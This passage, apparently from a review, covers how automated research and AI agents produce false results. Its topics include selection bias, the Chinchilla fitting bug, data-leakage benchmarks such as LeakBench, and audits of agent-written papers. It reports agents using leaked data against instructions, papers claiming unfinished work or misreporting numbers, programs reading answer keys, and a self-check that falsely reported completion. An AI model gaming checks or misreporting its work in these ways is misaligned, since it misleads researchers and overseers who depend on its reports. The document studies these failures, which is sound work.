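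Hu and Tang found that the amount of data had a similar effect. When their loops scored every rewrite on the same 16 examples, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out examples. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The standard deviation of a measured difference falls with the square root of the number of examples, so using 16 times as many cuts it to a quarter.

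None of this helps against a bug, because a faulty scorer that adds five points on 16 examples also adds five on 256. Retesting a winner on more data therefore helps to tell luck from a bug, although a lead that survives the retest may also be real.

The results of such a test can be hard to interpret. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for reward functions that used both random search and CMA-ES, an optimizer that generates new candidates around the best earlier ones. The search scored each candidate with 3 random seeds per training task, and the researchers then rescored the three finalists from each method with 10 new seeds. Every CMA-ES finalist's score fell. The CMA-ES winner scored 0.596 on re-evaluation, while the best CMA-ES score during the search was 0.707. Such a fall is expected when candidates are selected partly for lucky scores, but all three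 random-search finalists rose, one of them from 0.510 to 0.619. The paper points out that selection on noisy scores doesn't predict such a rise and that the new set of seeds may have differed from the old one. If the second measurement differs from the first in several ways, a change in the score can't be attributed to luck alone.

### Why repetition adds false confidence

The standard way to check a doubtful result is to run the experiment with more random seeds. This reduces random error, which makes a result caused by a bug look more certain.

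Suppose an agent compares a new idea with a baseline and makes n runs of each. The idea has no effect, but a bug adds 0.5 to its score, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), so the expected z-score, the difference divided by its standard error, is

z = 0.5 / √(2/n) = 0.5 √(n/2)

| Runs per arm | Standard error | Expected z |
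|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 5.0 |

Researchers usually call a result significant when z exceeds about 2. With 5 runs, the false gain would normally look like noise, and a careful researcher would drop the idea. With 50 runs it is significant, and with 200 the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is below one in a million. The calculation is sound, because the two arms do produce different scores, but ruling out chance doesn't make the bug any less likely.

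Research loops are especially vulnerable to this if they give promising candidates extra runs. When a bug gives a candidate a slight lead, the loop runs that candidate more times, and the added runs make the lead statistically significant.

Even when selection is the only problem, a standard confidence interval doesn't correct the bias, because it is centered on the inflated score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined benchmark scores of tuned language-model systems and found that reporting the winner's own score consistently overstated performance. With random search as the tuner, the average excess was 5.2 percentage points in one comparison and 1.5 in another.

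To correct selection bias, Hu and Tang recommend scoring both the original and the final version on examples that the loop has never used for selection. With 64 such examples, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Testing on fresh examples does not correct a scoring bug.

### When the search covers less than it seems to

The range of settings a search covers can also decide its conclusion. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* by repeating a well-known comparison of training algorithms. They trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. Some of the algorithms were simple and used one step size for all weights. Another was Adam, which adapts the step for each weight by dividing by a running measure of gradient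 size plus a small constant, ε.

When Cooper and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, the simple methods reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also tuned Adam's ε, all the methods performed about equally well. Either search alone would have supported a clear conclusion, but the two conclusions contradict each other. The error bars did not reveal the problem because they measure variation between runs, not the effect of settings that nobody tried. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that statistical significance can give false confidence here. They prove that a modified random search avoids contradictory conclusions within a given computing budget, but they do not guarantee that its conclusion is true.

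That example involved no bug, and a reader of the paper could see which settings the search had covered. Software can also narrow a search without the user's knowledge. Berling, Svahn and Said (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Defaults in Recommender System Evaluation*, found such a case in RecBole, a widely used framework for testing recommender systems, which suggest films or products. In version 1.2.0, both random search and Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose promising settings, stop after ten trials in a row without improvement. This rule does not appear in the main documentation, the configuration files or the logs.

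Berling and colleagues tuned six recommendation models. The three with the most demanding neural networks had 45, 60 and 100 possible combinations of settings. Their searches stopped after ten trials without progress, typically after 10 to 12 trials in total, so the best setting found must usually have been among the first few. A convergence plot of such a search would look reassuring, because the stopping rule guarantees a plateau at the end.

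The scores measure how well a model orders its top ten recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1. For NeuMF, the model with 60 combinations, one Bayesian search matched the exhaustive search at 0.2266 and another reached 0.2199. For RecVAE, with 45 combinations, three of the four shortened searches ended below the 0.2625 the model reached with its default settings. Shortening the search hardly affected the model with 100 combinations.

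These differences are small. In the scores that Berling and colleagues report for the film dataset MovieLens-1M, the six models rank in the same order under every search, so the early stop would not have changed which model looked best. With only two runs of each random strategy, they also could not separate the early stop's effect from ordinary variation. The stronger finding is that a researcher could truthfully describe a search space of 100 combinations when the software had tried only about a tenth of them. Two models with closer scores than these six could easily swap ranks, depending on which one the search abandoned first. The developers presumably meant the rule to save time, so it is not a bug in their code, but it has the same effect as one on a user who doesn't know about it.

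### The Chinchilla curve fit

An optimizer that stopped too early also affected one of the best-known results about language models. In 2022 Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to learn how to split a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Following this rule, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter.

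They estimated the best division in three ways. The third was to fit a formula to the final losses of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other five values come from the fit. The formula implies that the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is the computing budget and a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

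Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method. The data were not public, so they extracted them from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and computing budget from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave 240 usable points, with losses accurate to about 0.01. Their fit gave *a* = 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, compared with the published value of 0.454.

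The published confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was stranger than the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that their own 240 observations supported an 80 per cent interval about 50 times as wide. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower would need 2,500 times as many. That is 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500.

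Hoffmann's team later confirmed the cause. Their fitting program averaged the misfit over the data points when it should have summed it. The sum and the average have their minimum in the same place, but the optimizer, L-BFGS-B, stops when its progress becomes too small. Averaging over more than 400 points made each improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before reaching the minimum and returned the values it had at that point.

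The confidence interval came from bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the data, repeats the fit on each, and measures how much the answers vary. Each repeated fit also stopped early, so the values hardly moved from where they had started and the answers were nearly identical. The interval was narrow because the optimizer consistently stopped early, and more bootstrap samples would have given the same result.

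A second mistake made the published formula fit even worse. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent applied to numbers around 100 billion, the rounding inflates the formula's data term by about 13 per cent. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise value in comments in the paper's source file, and using it removed most of the visible misfit but not the effect of the early stop. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula with the precise values still recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit recommends about 20.

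The error had little effect on the main conclusion, because Hoffmann's other two methods had also given about 20 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla was sized using those methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance still held. The error mattered more for the fitted values, which other researchers had used in theories of why scaling laws exist and in calculations of the cost of running models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in the fitting procedure can change the conclusions and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the fits.

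The disagreement between 70 and 20 was visible in the original paper, since all three methods addressed the same question. But it could have arisen without a bug, because the formula might describe real training runs poorly. Besiroglu and colleagues could rule that out only by running the fit to completion, after which the same formula agreed with the other two methods.

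## Why optimizers select leaked data

Most bugs lower a model's accuracy, so a search that keeps the best trials tends to discard the trials that have them. Data leakage usually raises the score, and the more a trial relies on the leaked information, the better it ranks. A search can therefore select for leakage in the same way it selects for real improvements to the model.

Researchers often leak data even without automation. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 published papers in 17 fields with results spoiled by leakage. By mid-2024, their running survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, as Roth notes in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026). Both counts depend on how many papers people have checked, so they don't measure the share of papers affected.

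### The main kinds of leak

Textbooks warn most about leakage from preprocessing. To rescale a column, a pipeline subtracts the column's average and divides by its standard deviation. If the code calculates both from every row before splitting the data, the test rows influence the training data, but only slightly and without involving any labels.

Preprocessing that uses the labels is riskier. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in it. Suppose a postcode has two patients, one in the training set who survived (0) and one in the test set who died (1). The postcode's value is 0 if it is calculated from the training set alone, but 0.5 if it is calculated before the split, because the average then includes the test patient's outcome, which the model is supposed to predict.

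Related records can also end up in both the training and test sets. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examines a 2021 study that reported about 99 per cent accuracy at recognizing gestures in drone video. The recordings showed only six people, and the study most plausibly assigned individual frames at random to training or testing. The model would then have trained on every person in the test set. A rescue drone has to recognize gestures from strangers, and such a test could not measure that ability.

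Some columns contain information that only becomes available after the moment of prediction. A table of past hospital admissions may include the length of each stay, which helps predict death in hospital but isn't known when the patient arrives. Splitting the data correctly doesn't prevent this leak, because the column is in the training, search, selection and test data. The score will also be inflated on a fresh test set from the same database.

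The last kind of leakage comes from using the test data to make choices. A programmer might train two models, score both on the test set and report the higher score. Selecting the higher score biases the reported result upwards. Choosing columns by their correlation with the labels in all rows has a similar effect. Among thousands of columns of random numbers, a few will match the labels by chance in both the training and test rows.

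Research agents can build a leak into data they generate themselves. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a paper on classifying noisy waveforms. The agent generated waveforms from a standard curve, using different parameters for each class, and added noise. A later step fitted the same type of curve to each waveform, which recovered the parameters and so revealed the class. Accuracy rose from 40 to 68.8 per cent, exactly the gain in the original paper, and the agent took the match as confirmation. Curve fitting is a legitimate way to remove noise from real measurements, but this agent had chosen the curve itself, so its experiment could not show whether the step works on real waveforms.

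### LeakBench

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated modelling systems choose columns containing data from after the moment of prediction when such columns are available. The task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, and it was run on three datasets.

The largest dataset covered 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, after the team dropped two hospitals with implausibly few recorded deaths. Its records mark which diagnoses a patient already had on arrival. A model that predicts at admission may use those diagnoses, but not later ones, procedures or the length of stay. The second dataset, MIMIC-IV, contains 430,731 admissions to a single hospital. The model for this dataset predicted after 24 hours and could use laboratory results from the first day. The third dataset was synthetic and had three leaking columns. The team set the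 strength of those leaks to match an earlier analysis of real records.

Bao and colleagues measured performance with AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flagged patients who died, against recall, the share of deaths that the model flagged. Flagging more patients raises recall but usually lowers precision. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the death rate, which was 0.52 per cent in the 12 hospitals.

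When deaths are rare, a leak can raise AUPRC much more than AUROC. If 50 of 10,000 admissions end in death, a model without the leak might flag 125 patients to find 25 of the deaths, a precision of 20 per cent. A model with the leak might find 25 deaths by flagging only 50 patients, which raises precision to 50 per cent. AUROC instead depends on false alarms as a share of all 9,950 survivors. That share falls from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, which hardly changes the area under the curve. On MIMIC-IV, the leaking columns raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. If a search log showed only the AUROC gain, the leak would look like a successful experiment.

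The simplest system in the study was forward selection, which uses no language model. It starts with no columns and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the validation score most. On the synthetic task, it selected every leaking column in all 10 runs, each with a different random seed. The result was the same when Bao and colleagues had it maximize AUPRC instead of AUROC. In both cases, it added the first leaking column at about the third step. An AutoML program, which automatically compares models by cross-validation, also chose leaking columns.

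This result was close to inevitable, because the team had built the leaking columns to predict death. It shows that selecting leaked data requires neither a language model nor an intention to cheat, but it doesn't show that real tables often contain such columns. The real data are better evidence on that point, since forward selection also chose invalid columns in MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital records. A small language model that wrote its own code reached an apparent AUPRC of 0.28 on the multi-hospital records. When Bao and colleagues removed the leaking columns and refitted the same pipeline, AUPRC fell by half to 0.14, which was still far better than guessing.

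The team also ran larger language models as agents on the synthetic task, ten times under each set of instructions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used a leaking column.

| Instructions to the agent | DeepSeek V3 (August 2026) | GPT-4o (August 2026) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize AUROC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
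| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that a program will check for leakage | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Maximize AUROC, with feedback from the checking program | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

The first row is hard to classify as either a bug or gaming. The prompt did not say when the prediction would be made, so no instruction ruled out using the length of stay. Bao and colleagues call this a misspecified objective and treat only violations of an explicit instruction as close to gaming. By that standard, the September models had no violations. Adding one sentence solved the problem, although ten clean runs are still compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31 per cent. The August results are weaker evidence because the team no longer has the full logs.

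Agents don't always use leaked data. A chat session with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaking columns even without the instruction. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) looked for several predefined forms of leakage in runs of The AI Scientist v2, an automated research system, and found none.

Bao and colleagues' checking program checks where each column comes from. Someone first labels every raw column by whether its value exists at prediction time. A column the agent derives from others counts as available only if all its sources are, and a derived column with no declared source fails automatically. To compare this with a simpler filter, the team disguised the leaking columns, for example by renaming length of stay `severity_index`. A filter that searched for suspicious names caught the leak in all 10 runs before the columns were disguised and in none afterward, while the origin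 check still caught it every time.

The origin check can only be as accurate as its labels, which independent clinicians have not yet validated, and an agent can evade it by declaring a false source. But few other checks can catch this kind of leak. Training on shuffled outcome labels exposes some other leaks but would miss this one, because shuffling also breaks the link between length of stay and death.

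### How much each kind adds

Two studies from 2026 measured how much other kinds of leak inflate AUROC. Roth ran correct and leaky versions of the same workflow on up to 2,047 datasets, most from the public collection OpenML. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared five leakage mechanisms on eight datasets, with three types of model and five random splits, for 600 paired comparisons. The table gives the average inflation in points, where one point is 0.01 of AUROC.

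| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling calculated from all rows | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Missing values filled with medians of all rows | not measured | −0.1 |
| Columns selected before the split | 0.1, or 1.8 with many columns relative to rows | 1.9 |
| Target encoding before the split | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Training stopped at the best test score | 0.8 | not measured |
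| Random split of records that change over time | 2.3 | not measured |
| Best of 10 model configurations on test data | 4.0 | not measured |
| Best of 10 random seeds on test data | 4.5 | not measured |

The studies agree well where they overlap. Both found that scaling before the split, the textbook example of a leak, makes almost no difference on average. Most of the leaks that involve test labels or copies of test rows add a point or more, but Roth's data has two exceptions. Stopping training at the best test score added slightly less than a point, and selecting columns before the split added almost nothing unless there were many columns relative to rows. Sharma's results for column selection are consistent with Roth's, because Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset, which resembles Roth's condition with many columns.

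Roth's two largest figures are less certain. The leak-free version of the ten-configuration test picked a configuration at random, so some of the 4.0 points came from choosing a better model. Roth estimates that luck accounted for about 90 per cent of the gain in datasets of typical size, around 1,900 rows, but only about 10 per cent at 10,000 rows. That estimate relies on the 4.5-point gain for random seeds. In a second experiment in the same paper, the gain from ten seeds was only 1.6 points for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed. If the lower figures are more accurate, luck's share of the 4.0 points is smaller than Roth estimates.

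Averages also hide some severe cases. Sharma tested target encoding on a categorical feature unrelated to the outcome. The leak added 0.6 points with about 50 rows per category and 5.9 points with two. With two rows, each test row supplied about half of its own encoded value. In Roth's data, the worst leak on small datasets came from oversampling, which adds copies of rare cases to balance the classes. Oversampling before the split inflated AUROC by 24.7 points with 50 rows and by 6.9 points with 2,000.

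Leaks distort a search more than these averages suggest, because some models gain more from a leak than others. When Sharma copied test rows into the training data, random forests gained 2.55 points and logistic regression only 0.65. If two models of these types were equally good, the leak would put the random forest about two points ahead, and an optimizer would select it. Roth tested six types of model and found the strongest effect in decision trees with no limit on their growth, which can memorize every training row. A hyperparameter optimizer can't introduce a leak of this kind, but if the pipeline already has one, the optimizer will tend to choose settings that favour memorizing, which are often the worst settings for new data.

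Neither study measured the effect of columns recorded after the outcome. Such columns added 7 points on MIMIC-IV, more than any average in the table, although the data and models differ. Both studies also report their main results in AUROC, so they may understate the harm when outcomes are rare.

These sizes suggest which checks deserve the most effort. The first is to establish when each column's value becomes known, because using values from after the prediction time can cause the largest leak, and a test set from the same database won't reveal it. The second is to confirm that no choice of model, seed or setting used the test data. The third is to look for duplicates, people who appear on both sides of the split, and training rows that postdate the test rows. Preprocessing that uses labels comes next, followed by preprocessing that doesn't, with scaling last. Scaling is still easy to do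 correctly, because scikit-learn's `Pipeline` recalculates it within each training fold.

### Catching leaks in code

Static analysis tools examine a program's code without running it. In 2022, Yang and others built one that detects three kinds of leak: overlap between training and test data, repeated use of a test set, and preprocessing before the split. Its accuracy was 92.9 per cent, and later projects turned the method into plug-ins for programming environments. Drobnjaković and others built another tool, which tracks which part of the data each variable in a notebook could contain. About 93 per cent of its warnings were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many leaks it missed.

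Language models can also find leaks from a written description. Varga gave the gesture-recognition paper to six models, and all six concluded that the split was flawed. However, the prompt specifically asked whether the results were free of leakage. Varga tested only this paper, so the result is little evidence of how often the models would wrongly report leakage in a sound paper.

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and a research loop may run hundreds of trials before anyone reads the code. In a companion paper, *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), Roth proposes a library whose functions refuse to run when a call would leak data. Its `split` function records which rows belong to the training, validation and test sets. The `fit` function rejects test rows, along with any data that did not come from `split`, and preprocessing has to happen after the split. A program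 can call `evaluate` on the validation data as often as it likes, but `assess` accepts each test set only once:

```python
parts = ml.split(patients, target="died", seed=1)
a = ml.fit(parts.dev, "died", algorithm="logistic", seed=1)
b = ml.fit(parts.dev, "died", algorithm="rf", seed=1)

ml.assess(a, test=parts.test)   # returns a score
ml.assess(b, test=parts.test)   # error: this test set is already used
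```

The last line would have completed a comparison on the test data. In scikit-learn, the equivalent code runs, and the programmer can report whichever score is higher. Here `parts.dev` combines the training and validation rows, so the final model can learn from everything except the test set.

Roth acknowledges several gaps. The library can't detect a column that reveals the outcome under another name, so length of stay would pass every check. It also can't undo changes that a program made to the data before calling `split`. Its record of used test sets lasts for only one session. Many research loops start each trial in a new process, which would have an empty record, so the loop could score every trial on the same test rows without triggering the error.

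It is not yet known whether the library reduces mistakes in practice, because Roth left that question to a future experiment with programmers. A research agent that writes its own code could bypass the library by calling scikit-learn directly. The library also would not stop an agent from looking up a task's published winning solutions, a separate form of leakage according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026).

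## How research agents carry a wrong number into a written conclusion

A hyperparameter optimizer returns a score and the settings that produced it, and a person decides what they mean. A research agent also explains the score, plans the next experiment around that explanation, and writes a paper. At each step, a careful researcher might notice that something is wrong. Agents missed the problem in some studies and caught it in others, depending partly on the model and partly on what the checker could see and run.

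### Reading the number

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent for astrophysics, on 14 short tasks. Each task required running CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the light left over from the early universe, and saving the resulting curve. Rawat and Flek had a correct curve for every task, so they could check the output without relying on the agent's own account. They compared the language model GPT-4o-mini alone, CMBAgent built on that model, and CMBAgent with access to CAMB's documentation. They ran each set-up ten times on each task, for a total of 420 runs.

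The model alone usually failed to produce a usable file. CMBAgent without documentation produced one in 62 per cent of runs, but in 47 per cent of runs the settings were broadly right and the curve was wrong. About three quarters of the files that looked complete therefore contained a silent error. Documentation raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. With it, only 4 per cent of runs failed to produce a usable file, and most of the remaining failures were silent.

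Even with the manual, the agent failed almost every time on two tasks, scoring 0.09 and 0.02, while the other twelve averaged about 0.98. In one, most runs left out an option that controls how CAMB scales its output, so the curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent correctly calculated a separate value for each angular scale but then replaced them all with a single average. The manual explained how to call the functions but not which units or final form these tasks needed.

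A physicist who had seen such curves before would immediately notice a 100,000-fold error. The agent did not recheck its result, because this version of CMBAgent works in a single pass without a review step.

### Explaining it

Rawat and Flek also ran four larger problems, five times each, on a version of CMBAgent that plans its work, criticizes it and retries failed steps. In one, the agent had to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the galaxy's rotation speed. The estimates ranged from about 10 billion to 8 trillion times the mass of the Sun, against a published value of about 0.9 trillion.

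That spread was not visible in any single run. But three runs gave implausible values for how tightly the dark matter is concentrated, and one of those values was at the edge of the range the agent had allowed. When a fit ends at the edge of its range, the data often have not determined the answer. The agent mentioned the elongated shape of the uncertainty region in one run, but it did not attach a warning to its estimate in any run.

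The criticism is weaker for a second problem, which involved the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. Supernova data alone cannot determine this constant, because nearer, fainter supernovae would look the same as brighter ones farther away. Rawat and Flek found that the agent's estimate only reflected the range it had started from, yet the agent reported it as a measurement. They also say the agent departed from its instructions by estimating the constant at all, but the prompt in their appendix asks for that estimate. The agent's remaining mistake was failing to warn that the data could not determine the constant.

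Agents can also mistake a technical fault for a scientific finding. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and others in which AI agents wrote 936 studies. Some agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when a program makes too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Their scoring code had presumably counted each error as a failed answer.

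A number that matches expectations is harder to doubt than an unexpected one. The agent whose synthetic waveforms contained a leak trusted its result because it matched the published gain. A researcher might have asked why synthetic data would reproduce that gain to within a tenth of a point.

That case comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, which examined eight combinations of a language model and its surrounding software on the same 100 tasks, for 800 runs in total. The paper sorts the failures into 45 patterns, which appeared in all eight combinations, and attributes them to a shared weakness in checking: the agents do not reliably compare what they produced with what they found and revise it when the two disagree. This diagnosis is partly interpretation, because human annotators agreed less about lapses of judgement than about failures that left a trace in the files.

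### Building the next experiment on it

An agent's next experiment depends on the results it has already accepted. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and judged the results, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for papers written by AI.

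At one point, the agents kept testing hypotheses even though their baseline, the existing method used for comparison, performed 95 per cent below its published level. Trehan and Chopra call any comparison with such a baseline scientifically meaningless. For example, if the published method scores 80, a baseline 95 per cent lower scores 4. A new method that scores 6 then looks 50 per cent better, although it is far worse than the published method. The most likely explanation for such a low baseline is a bug in the agents' own code, which a researcher would normally fix before testing anything else.

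Another attempt set out to combine a planner that searches a tree of possible actions with a model of an unpredictable environment. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training code sent it whole batches and completed less than 1 per cent of the steps in an hour. The coding agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, then compared this version with a baseline on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must avoid holes. Neither method fell into a hole, so the experiment could not show which was better.

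In this case, a second agent, which evaluated the output, reported that the method no longer matched its name and that the game was too easy to test the hypothesis. In other cases, the evaluating agent missed obvious failures, which Trehan and Chopra attribute to the fact that it tended to read the coding agent's summary reports instead of the raw logs. In the project that became the accepted paper, no agent flagged degenerate output until a person intervened.

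More recent models make subtler versions of this mistake. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by asking scientists, nearly all of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. The agents knew the grading conditions in advance, had no time limit and could return to unfinished work up to five times.

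Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a limited check as proof of something broader, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, using the launch program's list as the reference. The second program reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent kept trusting that report in later reviews.

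In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognized an unmet requirement and carried on without fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its new method missed a target and did worse than the baseline on three further materials. It stopped improving the method and wrote a paper that reported these limitations. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, which is fair for a benchmark that asks for a successful method. But it is one of the better outcomes for avoiding false conclusions, because a disclosed failure does not mislead the reader.

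### Choosing what to report

An agent usually runs more experiments than it reports, so it has to choose which results to include. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, separately for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and selecting results after seeing them. The paper used an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the language models could not have seen the answers during training.

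In the first test, each system had to choose four datasets from 20 of increasing difficulty, seeing only a random name and the best previous score for each. Both systems tended to pick datasets on which earlier methods had done well, or the first few on the list. Their choice of metric also depended on list order, and they sometimes replaced the metric the user had specified. The paper reports no sign that they picked metrics to make their results look better.

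The leakage test used deliberately wrong labels. If 20 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a model that has learned the rule perfectly should score 80 per cent, and a higher score suggests that it has seen the test labels. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes generated their own data or used only part of the supplied data without reporting this in their papers.

The selection test found the most serious problem. Both systems rank their experiments internally before deciding which to report, and the ranking step had access to test scores. It favoured experiments that did well on the test data even when their training or validation results were weak. This is a design fault, so the reported result would be inflated even if the language model did not cheat and described its chosen experiment accurately.

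### Writing it up

The paper itself can also misstate what happened. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to compare each of the 135 papers with the agent's code and logs. It found that 114 papers failed at least one integrity condition. A paper can appear in several rows of the table.

| Problem | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Description does not match the code | 90 |
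| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as calculated | 2 |

The third row comes closest to invented experiments, but many of the false statements exaggerate real work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined the verdicts and found papers that claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had used nine.

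Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Of 211 reported results, 158 came from the experiment that the paper named. Of the other 53, 47 were real numbers that belonged to something else and 6 were missing from the files. The missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since some came from earlier literature and an agent may have calculated others while writing. After correcting for having sampled some kinds of claims more heavily than others, the team estimates that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers were real but misplaced.

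Several papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or one seed's result as the mean of several. One gave the new method a score that belonged to the baseline. Another reported that a quantum-computing method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only matching number in the files was a timing entry of 1.57 seconds. The writing step can therefore add silent errors. Code that copies results into a table makes the same mistake every time, whereas a language model filling in the table can get any individual number wrong.

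Both studies compare a paper with the records of its run, so a paper that accurately reports the output of broken code can pass. If an agent's scorer returned a log loss of 0.0 for any predictions and its paper reported 0.0, the number would be traceable. Neither study measures how often bugs corrupted the experiments. Some of the 114 papers that failed may describe sound experiments carelessly, and some of the 21 that passed may rest on faulty code. The row for held-out data is the closest to a pipeline fault.

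The failure rate also depends on which model judges the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, re-grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both models failed most of the sample and rated the papers by OpenAI's agents highest.

### Agents that found mistakes

The experiment Maier describes is the best evidence that agents can correct themselves. Over twelve weeks, agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a paper server and a chat system. People supplied topics, budgets and hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

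In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected something they had claimed before the study came out, making 32 corrections in all, often within hours. The share of mistakes they caught is unknown without a count of all the mistakes. It may have helped that negative results earned the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6 per cent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. A research loop that keeps only the highest score gives an agent no comparable reason to doubt a good result.

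One laboratory founded a journal in which agents reviewed each other's papers. When credit ran out and the reviewers stopped, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key while checking answers, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

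A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports both a success and a failure. In the system's autonomous mode, one agent chooses an open problem and writes the program that scores solutions, and other agents search for a solution that beats the published record. The system first runs the scoring program on cases with known outcomes. A second agent then looks for invalid solutions the program would accept and confirms that the problem is still open. After the search, an agent that has never seen the scoring program checks the result independently.

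Ganesan ran this mode from start to finish three times. One audit rejected a proposed task before the search began because the task cited an outdated record. In one run, the score ranked results in reverse, and none of the checks caught the error. This was probably because the known cases mostly tested whether the program calculated the right values, and a program can do so but still rank them in the wrong order. All three runs tied the published record, so the error did not produce a false discovery.

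### Why some checks worked

Faults were easier to detect with access to the code and logs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a language model that read only the finished paper was 51 per cent accurate at judging whether the research had one of the four faults. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74 per cent. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a judge that had every file found 81 per cent of the failures that human experts had marked, while one that read only a transcript of the run found 64 per cent. The judge with every file also followed a detailed procedure and could run code, so access to the files may explain only part of that gap.

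The journal's referees saw only the text of the papers. Maier reports that in a deliberate comparison of 16 flawed drafts with their corrected versions, the referees caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. The corrected versions discussed the weakness, but the referees could not tell whether a paper had disclosed a problem or hidden it.

Running code can settle such objections. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' ratings were therefore an informative but imperfect guide to which criticisms would change the conclusion.

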